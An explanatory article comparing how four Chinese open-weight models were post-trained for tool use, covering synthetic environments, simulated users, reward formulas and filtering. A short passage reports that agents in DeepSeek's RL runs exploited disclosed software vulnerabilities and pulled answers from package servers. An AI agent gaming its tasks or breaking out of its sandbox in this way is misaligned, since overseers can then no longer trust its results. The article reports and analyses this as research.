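# How Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 were trained to act as agents

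## The four models and how tool use is trained

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training on trillions of words makes it fluent and well informed, but it can still only write. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. For example, it might search the web, edit a file and run the tests, or look up a booking and change it. Ordinary text contains few complete records of such work, so laboratories teach it in post-training, which is all the training after next-word prediction that shapes how the model answers and acts.

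Between December 2024 and August 2025, four Chinese laboratories released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and published accounts of the models' post-training. During a task, an agent can carry on after an error, declare the job finished, or stop and ask the user. The rules used to score it in training make some of these choices more likely than others. The laboratories disclose very different amounts about those rules.

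### The four reports

All four flagships are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). Each model therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token.

DeepSeek-AI published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) in December 2024. It describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Alibaba's Qwen team published the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) in May 2025, on a family of eight models. The largest has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, and the smallest has 0.6 billion in total. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), from July 2025, describes the biggest of the four, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. In August 2025 Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published *GLM-4.5* (2025), on a model with 355 billion parameters,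 32 billion of them active, and a smaller model with 106 billion. None of these models is current any more. DeepSeek's report on V3's successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dates from June 2026, and by September 2026 DeepSeek-V4.1, Kimi K3, several versions of GLM-5 and newer Qwen models were also out.

The DeepSeek-V3 report, the oldest of the four, describes no agent training. Its account of post-training covers prompts for coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering, but no tool use, simulated users or training over several rounds of action and response. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report, published a year later in December 2025, describes how the DeepSeek family was trained for agent tasks.

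The Qwen3 Technical Report covers training for tool use in two sentences, which say that Qwen3 learns to call tools through the proper interfaces and that it goes through "complete multi-turn interaction cycles with real environment execution feedback". The report doesn't say how many tasks were used or describe the environments. It is much more specific about training on reasoning problems, for which it reports 3,995 problems with checkable answers and 170 training steps.

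Moonshot and Zhipu explain far more about this training than the developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 do. *Kimi K2* is most detailed on where the practice material comes from, and *GLM-4.5* on how Zhipu scores the model's attempts, with reward formulas for single tool calls and for whole tasks.

### A flight change, turn by turn

Suppose a traveller writes, "Please move my Friday flight to Boston to Saturday." The model has already received a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The list might include one tool that finds a booking, one that searches for flights and one that changes a booking. Zhipu gives a simpler example in *GLM-4.5*, a weather function that takes a city and a date. The user wants tomorrow's weather in Beijing and Shanghai, so the model works out tomorrow's date from the date in the message and writes two requests, one for each city.

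Such a request is a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format. Software outside the model recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Most systems write the parameters in JSON, a common notation for structured data. This makes program code harder to write as a parameter, because many of its symbols need an escape character in front of them. Zhipu put the parameters between XML-like tags, so GLM-4.5 can write most code without escape characters.

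In the traveller example, the agent looks up the booking and finds one seat on Friday evening. It searches Saturday and gets two flights back, an early one at no extra cost and an afternoon one with a surcharge. The request does not settle which to take, so the task is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the agent needs to do it correctly. The agent could choose for the traveller, but suppose it asks and the traveller prefers the afternoon flight. The agent calls the function that changes the booking and receives an error because the connection timed out. It tries again, the change goes through, and it reports the new departure time. Trying again after the error is a small example of persistence, which means continuing to work after setbacks when the agent could have given up or handed the task back.

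The whole record, from the traveller's message to the agent's last one, is called a rollout, or trajectory. A turn is one exchange within it, in which the model acts or speaks and the environment or the user answers. The reports don't always count turns this way. In its passage on function calling, the GLM-4.5 report uses "single-turn multi-step tasks" for those in which the model makes several calls in a row without hearing from the user again, and reserves "multi-turn" for those in which it also has to talk to the user. By that count, the rollout above has many steps and very few turns.

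Laboratories train agents without using real people's flight bookings. A tool simulator, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, can stand in for the airline. It generates plausible results and tracks the simulated state, so that a seat the agent has booked stays booked. Moonshot's simulator is also designed to produce occasional partial failures. A simulated user, which is a language model playing a persona, can stand in for the traveller. For software tasks, the laboratories actually run the agent's code and commands in a sandbox, which is an isolated machine or container, because invented test results would teach the agent little about programming. Moonshot's infrastructure runs over 10,000 sandboxes at once.

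### Imitation, then trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples. For agents, the examples are complete rollouts, and training raises the probability of each step the model is meant to write, given everything before it. Laboratories generate these rollouts by rejection sampling, in which existing models attempt the tasks, often many times, and only the attempts that pass a check are kept. People rarely write rollouts by hand.

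Both Moonshot and Zhipu filter their agent examples in this way. At Moonshot, a judging model compares each rollout with written success criteria for the task, and *Kimi K2* reports tens of thousands of training examples. Zhipu has several judge agents assess whether the task is complete and keeps only the successes. Neither team discusses how this filter affects rollouts in which the agent sensibly stops, for example because a booking cannot be changed or a traveller has not answered. These rollouts enter the training data only if the judge counts stopping as success, which depends on how the criteria are worded.

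Another limit of imitation is that a model trained only on successful rollouts never learns the consequences of its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning (RL) addresses this by training the model on its own rollouts. Each rollout receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The reward is verifiable if a program computes it or compares the result with a known answer, for example by running unit tests or checking that a booking database ends in the right state. Where no such check exists, a judging model can score the rollout against written criteria, which gives a rubric reward.

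### Scoring eight attempts against each other

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure means little until one knows how hard the task was. Group-relative scoring deals with this by having the model attempt the same task several times. Let it try the flight change eight times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Two of them end with the right booking and receive a reward of 1, the other six receive 0, and the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each rollout's score is its distance from that mean:

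$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $K$, here 8, is the number of rollouts. The two successes get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the six failures get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes what the model wrote in the two successful rollouts more probable, and what it wrote in the six failures less probable.

A success scores lower on an easy task. If seven of the eight attempts had worked, the mean would be 0.875, so each success would score only +0.125 and the single failure would score −0.875. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For mathematics and logic, Moonshot therefore tests each problem on the fine-tuned model beforehand and keeps those of moderate difficulty. Zhipu notes the same problem with batches whose rewards are all 1 or all 0, and moves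 its reasoning training to harder problems as the model improves.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 in the example, so the scores become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. *Kimi K2* and the agent section of *GLM-4.5* use the difference without this division. Moonshot puts it inside a squared expression, with another term that keeps the new model close to the old one. Zhipu's printed formula for agents contains only the differences, which always add up to zero (2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 in the example). A working version has to multiply each difference by a factor that depends on the probability the model assigns to its own rollout, as GRPO does, and Zhipu presumably left that factor out of the printed formula.

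Each rollout gets a single score, which applies to every step in it. If the agent asked which Saturday flight the traveller wanted in one of the two successes, and guessed correctly in the other, both rollouts receive +0.75, and training reinforces the guess as much as the question. If a failed attempt contains a good question followed by an incorrect change, the question also receives −0.25. These errors partly average out over thousands of groups, and the model learns to ask more often to the extent that asking raises the success rate. Asking can raise it only if somebody in the training environment answers; otherwise, a question uses up a turn without gaining any information.

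### What the model wrote and what it read

A rollout contains text from several sources. In the flight example, the agent wrote its reasoning, its tool calls and its messages to the traveller, and the airline's system wrote the list of flights and the error message. The model processes all of this as one long sequence of tokens, and a carelessly written training program would treat every token the same way.

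Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* describes the remedy: only tokens that the model generated are used for optimization, and "the environment feedback is ignored in loss computation". Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, so tokens left out of the loss don't directly affect the parameters. If the list of flights were included, a successful rollout would also make the model more likely to generate that list itself, with the same times and prices, which would train it to make up tool results. A long search result could also affect training more than the short call that fetched it, because it has more tokens.

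Masking the tool results only prevents the model from being trained to generate them. The results still affect what it learns, because the model reads them before writing its next step and the training signal for that step depends on them. For example, it becomes more likely to retry after a timeout message.

### What each report discloses

| Report | Synthetic tool environments | Simulated user | Verifiable rewards | Rubric rewards | Multi-turn agent RL |
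|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | not stated | not stated | yes | not stated | not stated |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | not stated | not stated | yes | partly | yes, in two sentences |
| *Kimi K2* | yes, for SFT data | yes, for SFT data | yes | yes | yes |
| *GLM-4.5* | yes, for SFT data | yes, for SFT data and in RL | yes | yes | yes |

Qwen3 is marked "Partly" because the Qwen team mentions customised scoring criteria for more than 20 kinds of task, and a judging model that compares answers with a reference, but doesn't describe a judge that works through a written rubric. DeepSeek-V3 also has a model-based reward, but its report gives no rubric for agent work.

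"Not stated" does not mean that a model had no agent training. Moonshot tested several rival models, including the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, on τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.1 on the retail tasks, against 70.6 for Kimi K2, and 32.5 on the telecom tasks, against 65.8. So a member of the V3 family could use tools competently in a retail setting months before DeepSeek published an agent recipe. Either general training carries over to some tool use, or the update included agent training added after the original report. The scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and they come from a competitor's laboratory.

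The entries for the simulated user matter most for whether an agent learns to ask questions. Moonshot describes its simulated users and tool simulator under SFT, as a way to make examples for the model to imitate. The abstract of *Kimi K2* mentions RL through "interactions with real and synthetic environments", but the RL section specifies only the real ones, which are code sandboxes, and doesn't mention a simulated user. Zhipu explicitly includes a simulated user in RL. In its multi-turn tasks, GLM-4.5 has to talk to this user "to obtain complete task information" before it can finish. Of the four reports, only *GLM-4.5* describes RL in which the agent's questions get answers that can affect the reward.

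## Making synthetic tools, tasks and environments

Besides the request itself, a practice task for an agent needs tools to call, something to answer those calls, and a way to tell whether the attempt worked. Real systems have all of this, but according to *Kimi K2*, cost, complexity, privacy and accessibility make them hard to set up in large numbers. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek therefore use language models to write much of the practice material. They differ in how much they invent, and in whether a model or a program decides that an attempt has succeeded.

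### Kimi K2's tools, tasks and judge

Moonshot started by collecting more than 3,000 tool descriptions from GitHub, all for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting language models to other software, so that developers don't have to connect every application to every tool separately. A small program called an MCP server gives the model a list of tools and passes its calls on to the software behind them, such as a calendar or a database. Because MCP tool descriptions share one machine-readable format, they are easy to collect for training.

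Language models wrote more than 20,000 further tools. Moonshot began with broad categories such as financial trading, software applications and robot control, divided each into narrower domains, and then generated tools for each. *Kimi K2* claims that the real and synthetic tools cover complementary areas. The category labels partly support this, since agriculture, real estate, legal compliance and robot control appear only among the synthetic tools. The report also has a separate scatter plot for each collection, in which similar tools lie close together. The plots show variety within each collection but, because they are separate, give little evidence of how far the two overlap.

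Moonshot next generated thousands of agents. In this pipeline, an agent is a system prompt (standing instructions that set out a role) together with a set of tools from the repository. A model then writes tasks for each agent, from simple to complex, and pairs every task with a rubric containing success criteria, the expected pattern of tool use and checkpoints for evaluation. For the flight change in the previous section, the rubric might require the agent to look up the booking before changing it, choose a new flight that leaves on Saturday, and mention the surcharge.

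The agent then attempts the task, talking with a simulated user and getting responses to its tool calls from a simulator. The simulator varies the outcomes by design, so some calls succeed, some partly fail and some produce unusual cases. For example, a search might return one airline's Saturday flights but time out for another's. Since the simulator can work from a tool's description, Moonshot wouldn't need to run the 3,000 real tools, and the report doesn't say whether Moonshot ran any of them.

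Finally, a judging model discards the rollouts that don't meet the rubric, and the rest become SFT data. Coding tasks run in real sandboxes, where test suites check the result. The introduction of *Kimi K2* describes the whole collection as "verifiably correct". That fits the coding tasks, but only a language model applying a rubric checks the simulated ones.

Moonshot doesn't disclose what share of rollouts passed the judge, or how Kimi K2 would have performed without this data. It says the data significantly improved tool use but gives no figures. Kimi K2's good scores on tool-use benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that any particular step of the pipeline helped.

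### GLM-4.5's mixture of synthetic and existing material

In *GLM-4.5*, Zhipu builds agent SFT data in much the same way, by collecting tools, writing tasks, generating rollouts and filtering them. It collects real tool APIs, MCP servers, simulated tools and agent frameworks, which are the programs that run an agent's loop of calls and results. For a mature framework, a model works out what the framework can do and writes suitable tasks. For a loose assortment of tools, Zhipu picks a representative subset and has a model write tasks for it. Existing models then attempt the tasks. Zhipu also adds a simulated user to tasks that need several tool calls, which turns them into dialogues over several rounds. The report gives no counts for any of these steps.

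Zhipu also trains GLM-4.5 on synthetic rollouts on a large scale before SFT. It does this in mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and post-training in which it lengthens the text the model can process to 128,000 tokens. Zhipu applies another filter later, when it trains the final model on the outputs of its specialist models. This filter removes truncated samples, checks that tool calls follow the correct protocol, and verifies that rollouts "reach the expected terminal states".

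For RL, Zhipu relies more on material that already exists. Its web-search tasks are questions that require facts from several pages. Some are generated automatically from knowledge graphs, which are networks of people, places and things connected by relations. One might link a painter to her teacher, the teacher to a museum he founded, and the museum to a town. The agent might be given only the painter's name and asked for the town's population, so it has to find the teacher and the museum on the way. For other questions, people help to extract content from several web pages and obscure parts of it. A botanist's name might be replaced with "a scientist who worked in two countries", so that no single search leads to the answer.

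The software tasks come from GitHub issues, in which users report bugs or request features, and from pull requests, in which developers propose changes to the code. Zhipu turns these into prompts with runnable unit tests. Moonshot also uses issues and pull requests for Kimi K2's RL. For general tool use, Zhipu also synthesises RL tasks using MCP servers and adds open-source collections that come with working environments, such as AgentGym.

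The Qwen3 report doesn't say where its agent tasks come from or how they were written or filtered. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that the Qwen team used RL on synthetic tool-use data. The report doesn't confirm this, but its mention of real environments doesn't rule it out, since synthetic tasks can be run in real environments. Lyu and colleagues, who built an open system for generating such data, note that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 neither released their synthetic datasets nor explained in detail how they made them.

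### DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the checking program with the task

DeepSeek uses its agent tasks for RL, so it needs tasks that it can score again and again as the model changes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists four types:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | synthetic |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | real | extracted from the internet |
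| Code interpreter | 5,908 | real | extracted from the internet |
| General agent | 4,417 | synthetic | synthetic |

There are 85,267 prompts in total, and none comes from actual conversations with users. Only the 4,417 general tasks, about 5% of the total, use the 1,827 synthetic environments. The other 95% use real search services, real code or a Jupyter notebook, in which the model can run Python. The report's introduction mentions more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts together, which could suggest that all the prompts belong to those environments.

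To build the coding tasks, DeepSeek mined millions of pairs of GitHub issues and pull requests and filtered them with rules and language models. Each pair it kept had to include a reasonable description of the problem, the developers' fix and tests for that fix. An agent then installed the software and its dependencies. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the developers' fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

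For the search tasks, a model starts from obscure entities in web text, explores each one with search tools, and writes a question and a reference answer. Several differently configured agents then try to answer the question. Another agent, which can also search, checks all the answers, and DeepSeek keeps the question only if the reference answer is correct and every attempted answer is wrong. DeepSeek also adds some examples from its existing helpfulness training data, and a model scores the responses to these against rubrics.

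To create general tasks, an agent starts with a category such as travel planning, gathers data from the internet or generates it, and stores it in a database. It then writes a set of tools, which are functions that query the database. Next it proposes a simple task, along with a solution program and a checking program in Python. The solution program can only call the tools and compute with their results, not read the database directly, so a working solution shows that the tools are sufficient for the task. If the checking program rejects the solution, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs each time and adding tools when the existing ones are not enough.

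The report's example is a three-day trip from Hangzhou in October 2025. The traveller doesn't want to repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and everything has to be in the city where they are staying that day. On the second day, the conditions for restaurants and attractions depend on the price of the hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and have ratings of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. If the hotel costs between 500 and 800 yuan, only one restaurant needs a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction can cost up to 180 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. The agent has 14 functions for looking up cities, hotels, restaurants, attractions, transport and weather, and one for submitting the plan.

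A plan like this is hard to find but easy to check. If a city has 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 20 attractions, there are 20 × 30 × 29 × 20 = 348,000 ways to fill a day with one hotel, two restaurants and one attraction, and the agent also has to choose the city. To check a finished plan, a program only has to look up a few prices and ratings. A second day with a hotel at 620 yuan, restaurants rated 4.2 and 3.9 and an attraction at 150 yuan satisfies the budget rules, but it would fail if the attraction cost 190 yuan.

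This approach only works when the request contains everything that matters for the score. A real traveller would probably care which cities they visit, and might dislike a plan that meets every stated condition. The checking program doesn't check for such preferences and accepts any valid plan. None of the 15 functions lets the agent ask the traveller a question, and in this example asking wouldn't help.

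As a last filter, DeepSeek ran RL on the generated tasks with V3.2 and kept those with a non-zero pass@100, meaning the model solved them at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, tasks with a broken checker, and valid tasks that are too hard for the model.

### Are the synthetic tasks hard, and does the training carry over?

To test how hard the general tasks were, DeepSeek ran V3.2-Exp, the experimental model that had written them, and leading closed models of late 2025 on a random sample of 50. Pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt, while pass@2 and pass@4 count a task as solved if at least one of two or four attempts succeeds.

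| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

V3.2-Exp fails most of the tasks it wrote because the writer develops the task and solution together, with as many revisions as it needs, while the solver is given only the finished request. With 50 tasks, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points either way, so the order of Gemini and GPT-5 could be due to chance, but the gap between V3.2-Exp and the others is unlikely to be.

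Low scores can also mean that the tasks are faulty, for instance because the checking program checks for something that isn't in the request. The best evidence against this as a general explanation is that GPT-5 solved 82% of the tasks in four attempts, since a model can hardly meet hidden requirements that often by luck. The remaining 18% may be hard or defective, and the results can't be used to tell which.

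The difficulty is also spread unevenly across tasks. If V3.2-Exp had a 12% chance on every task, it would solve about 40% of them (1 − 0.88⁴) at least once in four independent attempts. The actual figure is 26%, so its successes are concentrated on a minority of tasks that it can solve fairly often. This matters for group-relative scoring because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With groups of four, a model at this level would get no signal from about three quarters of the tasks. It would need larger groups, or enough progress on the easier tasks to start solving the others.

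In a second experiment, DeepSeek started from V3.2 after SFT and trained it with RL on only the synthetic general tasks, without extended reasoning before each step. It then tested the model on τ²-Bench and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two benchmarks in which agents work through MCP servers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls the improvements on all three "substantial" and plots them in a chart, but gives no numbers in the text. DeepSeek says it hadn't used these benchmarks' environments or tools in RL, so the result suggests that the model learned something more general than how to use a particular set of tools.

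For comparison, DeepSeek included V3.2-Exp, whose RL had covered only search and code environments, and reports that this training did not improve results on the three benchmarks. *GLM-4.5*, by contrast, claims that RL on web search and software engineering also improved general tool use and performance on other coding tasks. Neither report describes its experiment in enough detail to settle the matter. DeepSeek doesn't say that V3.2-Exp started from the same checkpoint as the model trained on synthetic tasks, so other differences between the two may have affected the comparison. Zhipu's example of the benefit is Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. After training on code, improvement there is less surprising than improvement in airline customer service would be.

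### DeepSeek trains a model to write better tasks

By 2026, DeepSeek was training its model to construct tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a triplet of problem, environment and verification system. A task is difficult enough if it isn't trivial, and correct if there are no critical flaws in the three parts or in how they fit together. DeepSeek continues to monitor tasks after they enter use, because each new RL run produces rollouts that can expose a flaw.

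For coding, DeepSeek starts from public GitHub repositories and from sessions in which its employees and partners used coding agents. It chooses sessions that were complex or in which the model did badly. One agent decides whether the project can run in a container and whether a program can check the results. It then picks a starting point in the project's history, designs the task and lists what the tests should cover. A second agent builds the environment, tries it out and deletes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task. An inspection agent then reads the environment and these attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the description and ways to pass without doing the work. If it finds a problem, a repair agent corrects the task and can also make a test point easier or harder. The corrected task then goes through verification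 again.

DeepSeek has reason to look for such shortcuts, because during RL it saw agents exploit recently disclosed software vulnerabilities and obtain answers from the servers that supply software packages. Real sandboxes give authentic feedback, but they also make exploits like these possible.

The general tasks now draw on actual use, unlike those of V3.2. Employees and outside partners use the latest model and volunteer their interaction data. DeepSeek uses the interfaces in this data to build imitations of business software with the same input formats, output structures and restrictions. It also collects complaints and failures reported by its employees and recreates the circumstances, including the tools and the user's behaviour, so that the model can practise on situations where it failed before.

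DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this post-training to better data and environments, because it left the training algorithms unchanged. The charts in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* show scores on coding benchmarks rising as RL continues, but the rise could come from more training as well as from better tasks. DeepSeek doesn't report a run with the same amount of computation on the older tasks, which would help separate the two effects. Other laboratories have also worked to improve their tasks and environments. For GLM-5, Zhipu built more than 10,000 coding environments from GitHub issues in nine programming languages and thousands more for command-line work. It also discarded any search question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

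### How realistic does a simulated tool have to be?

Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has an "inherent limitation" in fidelity. *Kimi K2* doesn't list its simulator's errors, but a language model simulating a booking system might accept a date in a format that the real system would reject, or resell the last seat ten calls after selling it. An agent trained on such a simulator could pick up habits that fail on the real system.

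DeepSeek's general tasks for V3.2 avoid much of this by using ordinary programs as tools. The hotel function reads from a database, so the same call returns the same hotels each time. Each environment takes more work to build, because an agent has to write and test the functions, whereas a language model can imitate a new tool from its description alone.

Consistency is particularly important with group-relative scoring. Suppose two rollouts on the same task make the same call, and a simulator that invents its answers returns a free seat to one and a full flight to the other. The first rollout may then succeed and the second fail, so the first scores higher because of luck, not better behaviour. Imitation learning avoids this problem because the model copies each successful rollout without comparing it with others. That may be one reason Moonshot describes its simulator, with its deliberately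 varied results, only as a source of SFT data, though the report doesn't give a reason.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether RL can work with simulated tools. Their system, SynthAgent, uses a large Qwen3 model to invent a job for a fictional person, a workflow for it and about four tools per task. It then rewrites the detailed instructions as a vague request and gives the missing details to a simulated user. A smaller Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters in total, simulates the tools. To keep the results consistent, the system stores each call and its result in a list for the task, and the simulator must reuse the stored result when a new call means the same thing. After training, these lists contained about 30 entries on average, so they fit easily into the simulator's prompt.

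With about 15,000 of these tasks and 4,000 mathematics and search problems, the team trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tested them on τ²-Bench and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), both of which run their tools as programs and check the final state. The results for the smaller model, with parts of the training left out, were:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench airline | τ²-Bench telecom | τ²-Bench retail | BFCL multi-turn |
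|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Tool tasks with full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Tool tasks with missing details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Simulated tools can therefore teach a small model skills that carry over to unfamiliar tools that work as real programs. But when the instructions were complete and no user took part, adding the tool tasks to the mathematics and search problems brought almost no improvement, and the retail score was even slightly lower. The large improvement came when the instructions left out details and a simulated user took part. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that when a request spells out the steps, all attempts look alike and group-relative scoring has nothing to compare. However, the ablation removes the vague wording and the simulated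 user at the same time, and τ²-Bench requires the agent to talk to a customer, so practice in conversation could account for part of the gain.

In another test, with 5,000 tasks, the team replaced the 30-billion-parameter simulator with one of 235 billion parameters, and the trained model did no better. Lyu and colleagues conclude that simulating a tool mostly requires formatting answers and recognising repeated calls. The result holds for their short tasks, which averaged 13 interactions after training, but it doesn't show that a small simulator could keep track of a complicated booking system over hundreds of calls. They also argue that the stored results make training more stable, but their ablation table doesn't include a version without stored results.

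The team also compared RL with SFT on the same amount of data, using rollouts from the large Qwen3 model for SFT. SFT brought much smaller gains. If the same were true of far larger models, Moonshot would get more from its simulated tasks by using them for RL as well as imitation, but nobody has published that comparison for a model of Kimi K2's size.

### What a filter for success selects

Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all discard failures somewhere in these pipelines. Their reports treat this as quality control, but it also changes how often the training data shows an agent continuing, finishing or stopping. The following is an inference from the published procedures.

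Take an agent that meets an error halfway through a task. It carries on with probability $p$ and otherwise stops and reports the problem. Rollouts in which it carries on pass the judge with probability $s$, and those in which it stops pass with probability $t$. Among the rollouts that survive, the share in which the agent carried on is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)t}.$$

Suppose the original model carries on after an error half the time, and 60% of those rollouts succeed. If the judge never accepts stopping ($t = 0$), the agent carries on in every remaining rollout, and SFT teaches the new model to always carry on. If the judge accepts 10% of the stops, the agent carries on in 86% of the remaining rollouts. If it accepts stopping as often as carrying on, the filter leaves the original balance unchanged.

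Rollouts in which the agent recovers from a simulated failure pass this filter easily. When Moonshot's simulator returns a timeout and the agent retries and completes the booking, the rollout meets the rubric and teaches the new model what to do after a timeout. The injected failures make such recoveries more common than they would be with perfectly reliable tools, so this part of the pipeline directly trains persistence, which is useful when faults are temporary.

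A justified refusal passes less easily. Suppose the traveller's ticket doesn't allow changes, so the agent should explain this and leave the booking alone. A rollout in which it does so fails if the criterion is "the flight is moved to Saturday", but passes if the criterion is "the agent recognises that the fare cannot be changed". The person or model writing the rubric has to think of this case in advance. That is possible for a restriction in the task itself, but much harder for a fault that the simulator introduces during the attempt, because Moonshot pairs the rubric with the task before the rollout begins. If the booking system breaks down permanently in one run, an agent that honestly reports the breakdown still fails criteria written for a working system. A lenient judge might accept the rollout anyway, but *Kimi K2* describes the aim of this stage as rollouts "where the agent finishes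 the task by invoking tools", which suggests that most of its rubrics require completion.

Zhipu's check for expected terminal states is ambiguous in the same way. An unchanged booking could be the expected state in some tasks, and *GLM-4.5* doesn't say whether Zhipu included any such tasks.

Filtering by outcome also lets some mistakes through. A successful rollout may contain pointless searches and a wrong edit that the agent later reversed, and ordinary SFT makes these steps more likely along with the good ones. For GLM-5, Zhipu keeps the erroneous passages in the text but excludes them from the loss, as it does with tool results. The model then learns to correct the mistakes without learning to make them.

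DeepSeek filtered the tasks for V3.2 so that every remaining general task has a solution the model found at least once in 100 attempts, and every remaining search question has a verified answer. An agent that says "no plan meets all your conditions" or "this information isn't available" is therefore always wrong on these tasks. During RL, it can learn that a solution exists if it keeps looking, which isn't always true of users' requests.

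The inspection process in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* might go further in the same direction for coding tasks. If a test expects something the description doesn't mention, that counts as an error, and the repair agent corrects it. This is sensible, because an agent shouldn't lose points for failing to guess, but it also removes incomplete requests from the training data unless somebody in the environment can supply the missing information. The failures that DeepSeek's employees report could bring some of these requests back, for example when a user complained that the model had made a change without asking, but the report doesn't break these failures down by type.

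## Rewards checked by programs and task outcomes

Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses the failed rollouts that labs discard when they prepare examples for the model to imitate. Agent tasks with a checkable result are often scored 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so the definition of success determines whether an agent is rewarded for carrying on, stopping or reporting a problem. *GLM-4.5* gives Zhipu's rules for tool calls as formulas, which makes them the easiest to examine.

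### GLM-4.5's two rewards for tool calls

Zhipu trains tool use both one call at a time and over whole tasks. For the step-wise training, it chooses tasks with a clear procedure and annotates the correct call at each step. The model receives the task and the earlier calls, writes the next response and gets the reward

$$R_{\text{step}} = F(a_t) \cdot M(a_t, a_t^*)$$

where $a_t$ is the model's call at step $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the annotated call. $F$ is 1 if the call follows the required syntax, and $M$ is 1 if the two calls are identical in the function's name, the parameters and every other field. Otherwise each is 0, so the model has to meet both conditions to get a reward of 1.

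Suppose the annotated call in the flight example searches for Saturday flights to "BOS". A call with "Boston" gets 0, even if the airline's system accepts both. The model also gets 0 if it searches for flights when the annotated first step is to look up the booking, although either order would work. Such cases should be rarer in tasks with a clear procedure. Despite these errors, the check is useful to Zhipu because it is exact, takes little compute, and also enforces the format.

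Zhipu acknowledges that these tasks are "static, predetermined decision flows", in which the model can't explore or plan for itself. In end-to-end training, GLM-4.5 therefore attempts the whole task before it receives a reward:

$$R_{\text{task}} = C(I, o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T) \cdot \prod_{t=1}^{T} F(a_t)$$

Here $I$ is the original task, $T$ is the number of calls, and $o_t$ is what the model receives after call $t$, either a tool result or information from the user. So $o_0$ is what it has before its first call. $C$ is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not, as determined by either a judging model or predefined rules in the environment. The product of the $F$ values is 1 only if every call has the correct format.

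The difference matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each call right 95% of the time has an average step-wise reward of 0.95, but it makes 12 correct calls in a row only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). The end-to-end reward, however, accepts any sequence of calls that completes the task, so the model can try a wrong flight number, read the error message and correct itself without losing any reward. It can't recover from a malformed call, because the formula requires every call to have the correct format.

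Zhipu's RL for search and software agents follows similar rules. The reward for a search rollout is the accuracy of the final answer, and for most software tasks it depends on tests. A malformed tool call ends the rollout at once with a reward of 0. If 1% of a model's calls are malformed, about 40% of rollouts that would otherwise have 50 calls end this way (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The rule strongly pushes the model to learn the format, but until it does, each extra call adds a small risk of a zero reward. A search agent that makes 50 calls gets only a single number at the end, although Zhipu describes the rewards in these settings as "dense", a term for frequent feedback.

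### How the formulas treat messages to the user

In Zhipu's step-wise training, the model's next response can be either a tool call or a message to the user, but the reward formula scores only calls. If the annotation contains a call and the model asks a question instead, there is no call to match with $a_t^*$, so the reward is 0 even if the question is sensible, such as which Saturday flight the traveller prefers.

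When the correct next step is to ask a question, there is no annotated call, and *GLM-4.5* doesn't state how Zhipu scores the response. The scoring method would affect which habits the model learns. Zhipu might leave these steps out, so that the model learns nothing from them about asking questions. It might give a reward of 1 whenever the model rightly makes no call, but then a useless remark would get the same reward as the right question. It could also use a judging model to compare the message with a reference.

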